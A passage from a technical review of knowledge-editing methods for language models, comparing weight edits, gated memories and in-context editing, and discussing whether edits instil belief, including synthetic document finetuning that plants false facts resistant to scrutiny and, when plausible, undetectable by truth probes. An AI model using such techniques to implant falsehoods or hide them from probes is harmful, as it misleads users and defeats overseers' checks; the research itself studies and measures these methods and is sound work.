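where Δ is how much training has changed an answer's log-probability, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With the original answer as the rejected one, training works directly against "Apple". But the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so the model can also lower it by making "Apple" unlikely without making "Amazon" likely.

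GLIME, a method by Jung, Son and Lim, applies preference training to long sequences of edits. More of its edits than AlphaEdit's held up on reworded questions, but the tests didn't include distracting text before the questions.

A simpler option is to fine-tune the model on many paraphrases of the new fact. Rewording should affect this method less because it doesn't depend on a single stored key. But the model may overfit and answer "Amazon" too often, because the paraphrases include no question to which "Amazon" is the wrong answer. Synthetic document finetuning extends this approach to whole documents that assume the new fact is true.

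The main comparisons for CoRE, the key adapter, RoSE, SUIT and Learn the Inference don't include fine-tuning on a large, varied set of paraphrases. This baseline is important because CoRE, the key adapter and RoSE all add varied text to the editing process. Without the baseline, we can't tell how much of their improvement comes from the text and how much from the way they use it.

Two other methods intervene while the model runs. REACT puts a gate in front of its edit, and the gate has to detect which questions the edit concerns. *The Anatomy of an Edit* steers the model's activations at places chosen by comparing successful and failed edits. Such steering, like SAKE, can act again on every prompt, so a good score on the doubt prompts would need to be read alongside a test in which the user gives a sound reason to change the answer.

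### Testing on unfamiliar contexts

A method that computes its edits from certain kinds of text should do well on more text of those kinds. The stronger test is a context that differs from anything used to compute the edit:

| Method | Text used to compute the edit | Test furthest from that text |
|---|---|---|
| CoRE | Names of the subject and both answers | Hop-word sentences in a user's message |
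| Key adapter | Other names, shuffled names and unrelated text | Benchmark paraphrases |
| RoSE | Several linguistic forms of each fact | Questions about facts from long conversations |
| SUIT | Ordinary prefixes | CHED's related sentences |
| Learn the Inference | The edit prompt, with and without the fact before it | Multi-step questions and questions about other properties |

SUIT's test on CHED most clearly uses an unfamiliar context, because SUIT's search doesn't use text related to the original answer. The context in CoRE's test is partly unfamiliar, because CoRE's prefixes contain the names associated with the hop words but not the hop words themselves or full sentences. The adapter helped much less on paraphrases than on alternative or shuffled names, two of the kinds of change it was trained on. None of the main experiments with these five methods put a user's objection or a long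 conversation before the question.

Nobody seems to have compared any two of the five methods under one protocol. MEMIT appears in most of the papers, but its scores differ too much between the CoRE and SUIT experiments for it to serve as a common reference point. A team that included two of CoRE's designers tested SUIT on CHED, but compared it only with MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

The closest thing to a shared test of these methods is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which MEMIT with a lower learning rate overfitted less than Learn the Inference. CoRE, the adapter and SUIT all improve on editors whose search for a value may have been badly tuned, so some of their gains might also disappear against a better-tuned MEMIT.

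## Weight editing compared with in-context and retrieval-based editing

Editing methods that store the new fact outside the model's weights fail in different ways from those that change the weights. A weight edit works only if the question produces a key close enough to the edited one. A gated memory works only if its gate matches the question to the stored edit, and an in-context edit works only if the right fact reaches the prompt and the model relies on it.

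### One reworded question through four editors

In an invented example, each editor has applied the edit "Tim Cook works for Amazon", and a user asks "Which company pays Tim Cook's salary?"

With ROME, the words before "Cook" shift the key, so perhaps 70% of the edit applies to the question. At 60% or 50%, "Amazon" would become less likely, but the edit would not suddenly stop working. Because a weight edit weakens gradually, it can still work after a considerable shift in the key.

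SERAC's scope classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the question falls within its scope. Let z* be the edit with the highest probability and β that probability. According to *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, the output for a question x is

h(z*, x) if β ≥ 0.5, and f(x) if β < 0.5

where f is the unedited model and h is SERAC's separate answering model. At β = 0.52, h can answer "Amazon". If a slightly different wording gives 0.48, the unedited model answers "Apple" as if nobody had made the edit.

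The version of the classifier that needs less compute turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and calculates the probability as e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. Training determines which wordings fall within that distance, so a question in an unfamiliar form can easily fall outside it.

GRACE also uses a distance, but measures it between vectors inside the model. Each stored key kᵢ has a radius εᵢ, and the stored value applies only if the current vector h satisfies ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ for the nearest key. In a model that generates text, the value replaces the vector at the prompt's final token. The edit prompt ends with "for" and the user's question with "salary?", so their final vectors may be far apart even though both concern Cook's employer. If the radius is 1 and the distance is 1.3, the stored value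 isn't applied and the model answers "Apple".

A larger initial radius would cover more rewordings, but also more unrelated questions. *Aging with GRACE* describes how the radii change as edits accumulate. If a new edit falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. An edit that moved Craig Federighi to Meta could therefore reduce the number of questions that trigger Cook's edit.

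A retrieval-based editor searches its stored facts and would probably find this one, because the question contains Cook's name. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), from *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), filters the stored facts by meaning and confirms which one is relevant. It then gives the model the question, the fact and an instruction on how to use the fact. If the search misses the fact, the model answers "Apple", as it does when a gate fails. The model can also answer "Apple" even when the fact is in its prompt, if it gives more weight to a later passage or to the user's objection.

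### Why SERAC fails on blanks

Ma and colleagues (2024) tested SERAC on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and found that its success rate fell from 97.9% on paraphrases to 1.4% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. They attribute the drop to SERAC's classifier and suggest that SERAC could match IKE if the classifier were perfect.

Reversion scores, which measure how often the original answer appears, give a rough check on how often SERAC's gate misses. The unedited model answers whenever the gate misses, so if the gate nearly always missed, SERAC should return the original answer about as often as an unedited model does. KN can stand in for the unedited model, since its edits had almost no effect. With a profile and a pronoun, the original answer appeared in 43.4% of SERAC's outputs and 43.3% of KN's, which is consistent with the gate nearly always missing.

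On blanks without context, though, the figures were 28.6% and 47.2%. The classifier probably passed a fair share of the blanks to the separate answering model, which got them wrong. That model started from a Llama with only 160 million parameters, so improving the classifier alone might not be enough.

### Two conflicting results for IKE

IKE appears much more robust in one study than in another. Ma and colleagues tested 14 combinations of rewording and added context. On CounterFact, IKE gave the new answer more than 90% of the time in eight of them, with a low of 74.7%. On zsRE, it exceeded 90% in only four, with a low of 33.0%. When Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits, IKE succeeded on 0.4% of edit prompts and 0.3% of paraphrases, and they left it out of their main comparison.

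| | Ma and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 chat (7 billion) | Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) |
| Active edits | 1 | 1,000 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 16, chosen for similarity | Not described |
| Rule for success | New answer in the first sentence | New answer and no original answer within 50 tokens |

Distracting text can't explain the gap, because the 0.4% comes from prompts with no sentence in front. The scoring rule explains some of it, since IKE scored 68.8% when Park and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the two answers. But the stricter rule alone couldn't reduce a score of 98% to almost zero unless nearly every output mentioned the original answer, and Ma and colleagues found that answer in only 1.3% of IKE's outputs on paraphrases.

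The number of edits shouldn't matter in itself, because IKE doesn't change the model's weights. With 1,000 edits, the other 999 facts can interfere with a given one only if they enter the prompt or cause the system to select the wrong fact. The 1,000 edits and their worked examples wouldn't all fit in Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens, so a test that pooled them would have had to leave most of them out.

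Another result from Park and colleagues suggests that something went wrong with IKE. Under the same 50-token rule, the unedited Llama 3 succeeded 40.1% of the time after a sentence that only named the new answer. IKE's prompt states the whole new fact, so it should do at least as well, but it scored below the 1.3% that the unedited model reached with no added text.

The most likely explanation is that the prompts usually lacked the relevant fact when the model generated its answers, or that their format led the model to write something other than an answer. The prompts apparently contained something, because IKE scored 37.7% on neighbouring facts, compared with 48.1% for the unedited model. These are inferences, because Park and colleagues don't describe how they built the prompts.

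So the 0.4% is poor evidence against in-context editing, but the scores above 90% are optimistic because Ma and colleagues supplied the right fact every time, whereas a deployed system would have to find it. They note that a system that doesn't know which edit applies may also choose poor worked examples. In one case from *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, IKE failed on both the original question and its paraphrase, probably because some of its "retain" examples were about languages, while the edit was about a location.

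### Rewording, distraction and contradiction side by side

Ma and colleagues used one protocol on zsRE to test edited facts under rewording, added context and contradiction. They measured how often Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) gave the new answer after a single edit.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit question | 95.9% | 92.5% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Paraphrase | 76.5% | 78.5% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
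| Fill-in-the-blank | 35.1% | 37.5% | 2.1% | 92.7% |
| Subject's profile first | 20.9% | 40.3% | 78.0% | 93.9% |
| Unrelated profile, then subject's profile | 20.1% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 73.5% |
| Subject's profile and a pronoun | 8.7% | 15.1% | 18.9% | 72.3% |
| User doubts the answer | 40.1% | 47.3% | 20.0% | 7.4% |

IKE holds up best against rewording and related text. Some of its lead over SERAC comes from the test set-up, which gave IKE the fact automatically but required SERAC to match the question to the edit. SERAC handles ordinary paraphrases almost as well, so a gated memory like SERAC can be a good choice when users' questions resemble its training examples.

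Weight edits again suffer little additional harm when an unrelated profile comes before the subject's profile, but IKE's score falls by 20.4 points and SERAC's by 57.5. IKE still has by far the highest score, and on CounterFact the same change raised its score from 93.2% to 98.3%, so its loss on zsRE may not be typical.

When the user expresses doubt, the weight edits do better than IKE, which matches the HalluEditBench results for Llama 3 and Mistral.

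The same pattern held when Ma and colleagues updated GPT-J with true facts about real changes. IKE scored higher than ROME on paraphrases (85.4% against 73.9%), fill-in-the-blank prompts (55.7% against 37.0%) and prompts preceded by related text (96.9% against 84.4%). ROME again did much better when prompts cast doubt on the edited fact.

Ma and colleagues propose detecting doubtful questions before IKE answers them. A retrieval system could also place the stored fact after the user's objection, along with its date and source, which a weight edit normally lacks. This could help the model judge whether the user is right.

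### A newer comparison with a reasoning model

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared nine editors that change or add parameters with GRACE and SCR. The models generated their answers freely, and Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) judged whether each answer was correct. On 250 sampled cases, its verdicts agreed with people's 96% of the time. These are results on zsRE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

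| Editor | One edit: edit question | One edit: paraphrase | One edit: related consequences | Edits in sequence: edit question | Edits in sequence: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 4.4% | 3% | 3% |
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 18.0% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 8.9% | 46% | 35% |
| WISE | 8% | 5% | 2.6% | 2% | 2% |
| GRACE | 31% | 3% | 4.0% | 38% | 3% |
| SCR | 85% | 84% | 41.9% | 90% | 90% |

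"Related consequences" are questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require further reasoning. SCR scores far higher on all of these measures, and its scores barely drop when the question changes. Ren and colleagues report that it also outperformed the weight editors on larger models, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

GRACE scores the same on paraphrases as the unedited model, a clear sign that its gate fails to open for them. But it also fails on 69% of the edit questions themselves, where the gate should be most likely to open. One probable reason is that a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before answering. Ren and colleagues found that edited models often produced the right next token and then returned to outdated knowledge as they reasoned.

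That may also explain why ROME scores only 36% on the edit question but no worse on paraphrases, at 42%. With about 100 questions, the difference could easily be chance. This model's reasoning seems to be a bigger problem for edits than rewording is.

SCR apparently comes from some of the same researchers, so an independent replication would be useful. The scores also don't cover distracting passages or users who object, so we can infer little about how SCR handles either from its lead on paraphrases. SCR left accuracy on unrelated questions unchanged at 15.5%, while ROME lowered it to 3.0%.

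### What accumulated edits do to the weights

A new entry in a text memory leaves the model as it was, whereas repeated weight edits build on one another. Ren and colleagues explain the resulting damage by the uneven variation of hidden vectors, which differ a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For n sampled vectors, they define the relative change in direction k as

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

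where c_k is the edit's effect in that direction and σ_k is the corresponding singular value, which measures how much the vectors vary there. A change of 0.1 is minor where vectors typically vary by 10 (R_k = 0.01) but enormous where they vary by 0.001 (R_k = 100).

Their measurements support only part of this explanation. In the Llama 3.1 layers they measured, which ranged from the 5th to the 30th, a single ROME or AlphaEdit edit gave R_k above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions. Yet the two editors behave very differently after many edits, so a high R_k doesn't by itself predict collapse. R_k also correlated with falling scores for ROME and MEMIT over a series of edits, but R_k and the scores both change as edits accumulate, so some correlation would be likely even without a causal link.

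Ren and colleagues' comparison of the ten main directions at layer 30 before and after editing gives a clearer picture. A score of 1 means close alignment. ROME scored 0.97 after 10 edits and 0.27 after 20, while AlphaEdit still scored 0.97 after 1,000. This fits AlphaEdit's better survival in the table, although its edits still fail on most paraphrases.

A model with edited weights answers as fast as it did before the edit, while SCR has to search its memory and process a longer prompt for every question. SCR is faster at making the edit, because it only stores a sentence. Ren and colleagues found no method that did well on both editing time and answering time.

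### Combining weights with retrieval

Some systems change the weights once to make a model better at using retrieved facts. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes earlier work that trains models on prompts containing edits, so that later facts can be supplied as text without further training. Another design leaves the main model frozen and converts each edit into soft prompt tokens, which are trained vectors used in place of words in the prompt. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a model trained to reason from edited facts scored about 10% higher on paraphrases than EditCoT, which revises the chain of thought instead.

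WISE combines the families differently, using a router and edited weights, either of which can fail. Its paraphrase score of 5% in the comparison above shows that adding a router doesn't guarantee robustness.

A system could also store the same fact in both the text memory and the model's weights, so that the weight edit supplies "Amazon" when the search misses it. If the search failed on 10% of questions and the weight edit independently failed on 25%, both would fail on 2.5%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an unusual wording can make both fail. The weight edit would still have its side effects. If Cook later moved to Google, updating only the text memory would leave the model with "Google" in its prompt and "Amazon" in its weights.

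## Whether an edit changes what the model believes

An edited model can answer "Amazon" when asked about Tim Cook's employer without treating his move as something that happened. Meng and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they presented ROME, writing that "knowing differs from saying" because someone who knows a fact can use it in many contexts. Their best-known edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and they claimed that the edited GPT-J could apply this in very different contexts. By that standard, the failures under rewording, distraction and step-by-step reasoning suggest that many edits change only what the model says. Whether such a model believes the new fact depends on the definition of belief.

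### What "belief" could mean

Belief could be a stable disposition, so that a model believes Cook works for Amazon if it answers and acts accordingly in many situations, including when a user objects. Belief could also be an internal representation that plays the same role in the network as the representations of facts the model knows. Or it could require consistency, so that a model believes the new fact only if its other beliefs fit with it.

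A sceptic can argue that the word "belief" adds nothing to a list of behaviours. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post on a partial replication of earlier work, comes close to this view. It argues that language models have something more like a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

| Account of belief | What it predicts if the edit from Apple to Amazon succeeds |
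|---|---|
| Stable disposition | The model answers "Amazon" in any wording, uses it when planning Cook's commute, and keeps to it when a user doubts it without giving a reason |
| Representation | A detector trained on other facts classifies "Cook works for Amazon" as true and "Cook works for Apple" as false |
| Consistency | The model accepts that Amazon employs Cook, rejects the statement that it doesn't, and expects Apple to have a new chief executive |
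| List of behaviours | Nothing general, since each test has its own result |

The word "belief" is useful if a model that passes some of these tests is more likely to pass the others. This connection seems weak for locate-then-edit methods. Rosati and colleagues found that success on short prompts barely predicted whether a model used the new fact in an article, so listing the model's behaviours may be the best way to describe those edits. The word would be more useful for an editing method whose edits passed or failed most tests together.

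### Asking for the fact in reverse

A model that believes Tim Cook runs Amazon should answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs Amazon. Using ROME to edit that claim into a model does little to produce this answer, because ROME ties the change to the key at "Cook", while the reversed question produces a key at "Amazon".

*But is it really in Rome*, a 2022 forum post about ROME, listed this one-way behaviour among the method's limitations. It also argued that the knowledge doesn't seem to be located in a single layer, because editing works better when MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J.

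*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested more editors with a benchmark called BAKE. Most performed poorly when the edited model was asked for the new fact in reverse. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat. The paper concludes that the methods often rely on memorisation rather than understanding.

That conclusion is too strong if the standard is what the model knew before the edit. Unedited models often fail to answer "B is A" after training on "A is B", a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. A fact the model learned in only one direction during original training would therefore fail the same test. The failure is more serious for well-known facts, because the training text usually states them both ways. After a one-way edit, the model might say both that Cook runs Amazon and that Andy Jassy, its actual chief executive, does.

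The model's structure also affects whether an edit carries over to related facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained language models on a dataset of relations between entities. Some of the models developed a bilinear representation, in which something like a matrix for each relation links the subject's vector to the object's. When the researchers edited one fact in these models, the reversed fact and other logically dependent facts changed with it, which did not happen in models without this structure. The results don't show how much of this structure a model trained on ordinary text has.

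Passing the reversal test might not require a single belief either. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse. These methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model's internal vectors suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries. If models generally store facts this way, an edit that installs two entries is no more superficial than ordinary knowledge.

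Diffusion language models fill in missing words in any order, so they can in principle answer in both directions, but an edit fitted to one key can still fail on the reversed question. The method in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore installs keys from both sides of the statement.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that the standard tests miss a basic failure because they never include a prompt for which the new answer would be wrong. In one example, they edit a model to give the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux as English instead of French, then ask it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had understood the edit should not answer "English".

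They also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. Nine locate-then-edit methods each made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The table shows how often Llama 3's output exactly matched the word the editor had inserted, such as "English". Ideally, the last two columns would be close to zero.

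| Dataset and editor | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE, MEMIT | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| MQuAKE, AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| WikiCounterfact, MEMIT | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
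| WikiCounterfact, AlphaEdit | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The scores are high partly because "is" and "is not" come after the subject's name, so only later attention layers can process the two prompts differently.

The last column is the least surprising. To edit in "is not English", the method searches for a value that makes "English" likely after "is not". Nothing in that objective represents a denial, so the scores reflect a limit of the editing procedure.

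The middle column is better evidence of a superficial edit, but the main results lack an important control. They don't show how often the unedited Llama 3 completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". Jiang and colleagues found that unedited models can mishandle negation too. If unedited facts failed at a similar rate, the edited fact would hold up under negation no worse than the model's ordinary knowledge.

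Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. WikiCounterfact is an exception for prompts with "is not", where MEMIT's rate was only 6.2%. The results evidently depend a great deal on the prompts or answers in each dataset.

In another test, the model had to judge whether a sentence containing the edited fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of edit prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%.

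Every statement in this test should be true after the edit, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. A score of 14.9% means the model usually did not answer "true" when shown the edited fact. One reason may be that the edit makes "English" more likely as the next word, which doesn't help when the correct answer is "true". The model's original knowledge may also lead it to answer "false".

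A general preference for answering "true" or "false" could distort these scores, though. After EMMET's edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to only 38.2% of MQuAKE's edit prompts but got 74.1% of the true-or-false questions right. An edit seems unlikely to teach a model to recognise a fact it usually can't state, so some of the correct answers probably came from a tendency to say "true".

Liu and colleagues compare editing with an adversarial attack, which changes an input as little as possible to produce a chosen output. Both search for the easiest way to reach a target, so both may find a shortcut that has little to do with meaning. Liu and colleagues consider this a basic conflict in the approach. But Zhang and colleagues reduced overfitting by including facts with other answers when searching for the value, and an editor could include negated prompts in the same way. It is unclear whether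 the model would then handle new negations or only those used in the search.

### Training on documents that assume the fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a very different method could produce something closer to belief. They measured "belief depth" by whether the model uses the new fact in related tasks (generality), whether the fact holds up under scrutiny (robustness), and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

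Their main experiments inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). They grouped the facts by how plausible the model should find them:

| Group | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
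| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning as ways of inserting these facts. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on generated documents that treat the fact as true.

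To edit Tim Cook's employer, the document method would begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which he works for Amazon. The description would add many details missing from the bare statement, which might include when he left Apple, who replaced him and how investors reacted.

A language model then lists types of document that could mention the move, such as news articles and textbooks. For each type, it generates ideas for specific documents and writes them. One might be a business-school case about the change of leadership at Apple. It then reviews and revises each document, mainly to make it agree with the description and support the new fact more directly. One round of revision made the training more effective, but a second didn't help further.

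Next, the researchers put the same short tag in front of each document and exclude the tag from the training loss, so the model never learns to produce it. They also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, the trained model brings up the inserted fact in conversations about other things. One model, trained on a false claim about a drug for ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers think the tag gives the model a cue for when to bring up the fact, so the model can learn it without mentioning it in unrelated conversations.

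Finally, they use LoRA to train the model to predict each next word of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and cost about $80 per fact to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5. The model typically began to favour a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more.

### Using the new fact in distant tasks

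One inserted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied this fact in other contexts, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, and asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the temperature. They also asked for rough estimates that depend on the fact indirectly, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

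Both prompting and document training led the model to use most of the false facts in these tasks, except for the egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly on all of the tasks. In one example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios. The document-trained model used this to recommend courses for a finance degree, while the AlphaEdit model gave general advice that didn't mention it.

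Variety in the documents mattered. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model answered direct questions about the fact about as well as it did with more varied documents, but it used the fact much less in indirect tasks. Testing only direct questions would have missed this difference.

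More recent results suggest that this generality has limits. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task.

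The two sets of results measure different things. A false baking temperature gives a definite number to put into the oven's code, while a document about the gig economy doesn't imply one right way to complete a task. Still, the 2026 results show that training on documents can change a model's direct answers without changing what it does.

### Resistance to scrutiny

Prompting did far worse than training on documents when Slocum and colleagues challenged the false facts. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and some defended it with details from the description.

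One false fact was that Kansas voters had removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. When told to answer from common sense, the document-trained model repeated this claim, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that the vote had failed.

The egregious facts stayed brittle even after document training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training predicted much of the edit's later success (r² near 0.6 for most measures). The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

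Longer reasoning didn't undo the false facts either. The researchers inserted six of them into Qwen3, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and had it question its own knowledge while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false fact and the true one during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. By contrast, ordinary edits often fail when a model reasons step by step. The researchers acknowledge that models may not yet have learned to use extra reasoning to question what they believe, so a future model could be better at rejecting inserted facts.

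When the model appeared to find the true account through a web search, its support for the document-trained false fact fell substantially. But for most types of fact, the same kind of search result giving the false account persuaded an unedited model about as much. On this test, the inserted facts were therefore no easier to dislodge than genuine knowledge. The drop in support would still be a problem for anyone who relies on an inserted fact in an agent that reads the web.

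A model might pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the edited fact. To check this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then gave it tasks in which a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often abandoned the false fact, while the document-trained model kept to it more often for subtle facts and those from before the knowledge cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to pretend.

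### What the probes detect

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, using 200 multiple-choice statements and vectors from layer 35. When they then tested the probes after either prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the inserted fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most egregious facts.

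Prompted models passed this test even though they often stopped asserting the fact when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a model's representation of a fact as true even if the model has no stable disposition to assert it, so the two accounts of belief can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any probe could separate inserted falsehoods from genuine truths. They inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and included another 20 facts in the test without inserting them. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the inserted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising recent training.

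The probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. So only highly plausible falsehoods became indistinguishable from genuine knowledge to this type of probe, which looks for a single direction in the vectors.

A probe may detect an edited fact even if the model believes it. The researchers found that some of the features the probe used concerned false claims, but others concerned hypothetical scenarios or how normal something was. The synthetic documents used words suggesting surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

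### How fair the comparison with AlphaEdit is

AlphaEdit replaces one object with another in a short sentence, while the facts in this study were descriptions several paragraphs long. Slocum and colleagues therefore split each description into single claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite them in the form AlphaEdit needs. Some of the rewritten claims, such as one about the exact margin in the Kansas vote, still had long subjects and objects.

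This conversion put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. The model couldn't connect the separate claims when they had too little context, and when they had too much, the key at the end of the subject also represented the surrounding words. Several claims about one subject also interfere with each other because their keys are nearly the same.

Document training also used far more data than AlphaEdit, with 20 million tokens about one fact compared with a list of short sentences. The researchers gave AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim, but this didn't consistently help, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. However, the added rewrites were still short sentences about the same claims and lacked the variety that made document training work.

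A fairer test would use the kind of fact AlphaEdit was built for. Researchers could use AlphaEdit and document training to insert the false claim that Tim Cook moved to Amazon, then ask each edited model to estimate Amazon's executive travel budget and have another model dispute the claim. They could also test document-trained models on reversed and negated statements, which aren't among the main tests of belief depth. The existing results show that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for inserting long, connected stories, but they are weaker evidence about how deeply it can change a single fact.

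Document training is also expensive. Correcting a thousand facts at the study's standard settings would require generating 20 billion tokens, at a cost of about $80,000. Fewer documents are often enough for plausible facts, but document training still takes far more work than an edit that finishes in seconds.

### What a rational change of belief would require

A commenter on *But is it really in Rome* noted in 2022 that editing a model's understanding would be underspecified even with ideal powers to edit, because the editor would still have to decide what else to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) develop the point in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, using philosophical work on belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should respond to new information.

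The classical theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three founders, requires an agent to keep its beliefs logically consistent. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent should give up the ones that explain and inform least. AGM treats belief as all or nothing, while Bayesian theories give each belief a probability and revise it in light of the evidence. Hase and colleagues adopt the Bayesian standard.

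Neither theory can work from a triple alone. "Tim Cook works for Amazon" could be true in many ways. Cook may have resigned from Apple, Apple may have dismissed him, or Amazon may have bought Apple. If Amazon bought Apple, he might still run the iPhone business, and a model that continued to connect him with Apple wouldn't be making a mistake. The edit doesn't specify what happened, so it doesn't settle whether Apple needs a new chief executive.

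Two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different beliefs. To judge whether an edited model's conclusion is irrational, a researcher would therefore have to know what else the model believed before the edit. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that took this into account.

Because an edit comes without a source or any surrounding conversation, its goal is also unclear. A developer correcting an error probably wants the model to accept the change, while a user who makes the same claim in a chat may be lying. Researchers who test editing rarely specify which case they mean. Some of the facts they use are also vague. For example, CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", although he has several others.

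A model can express 80% confidence in the answer "Amazon" by giving that word a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability near 100% to the words "Amazon, I'm 80% sure". Most editing methods change only the probabilities of answers, so the model's stated confidence might not change with them.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues measured how far an edited model falls short of the Bayesian standard by using artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer. They generated a 204-million-token corpus of simple sentences based on Wikidata, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model on the corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

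Their ideal reasoner estimates probabilities by counting sentences. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible answer, so that no answer is impossible:

p(answer) = (1 + number of sentences giving that answer) / (total of these values over all answers)

To judge a fact that depends on another, a rational reasoner averages over the possibilities for the second fact. As an invented example, suppose Cook could work only for Apple or Amazon, and eight sentences say he works for Apple. The probability that he works for Apple is then 9/10. If 80% of Apple's staff and 10% of Amazon's live in California, the probability that Cook lives there is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. An edit that counts as 1,000 sentences for Amazon raises the probability that he works for Amazon to 1,001/1,010. The probability that he lives in California then falls to about 11%, even though the edit doesn't mention California.

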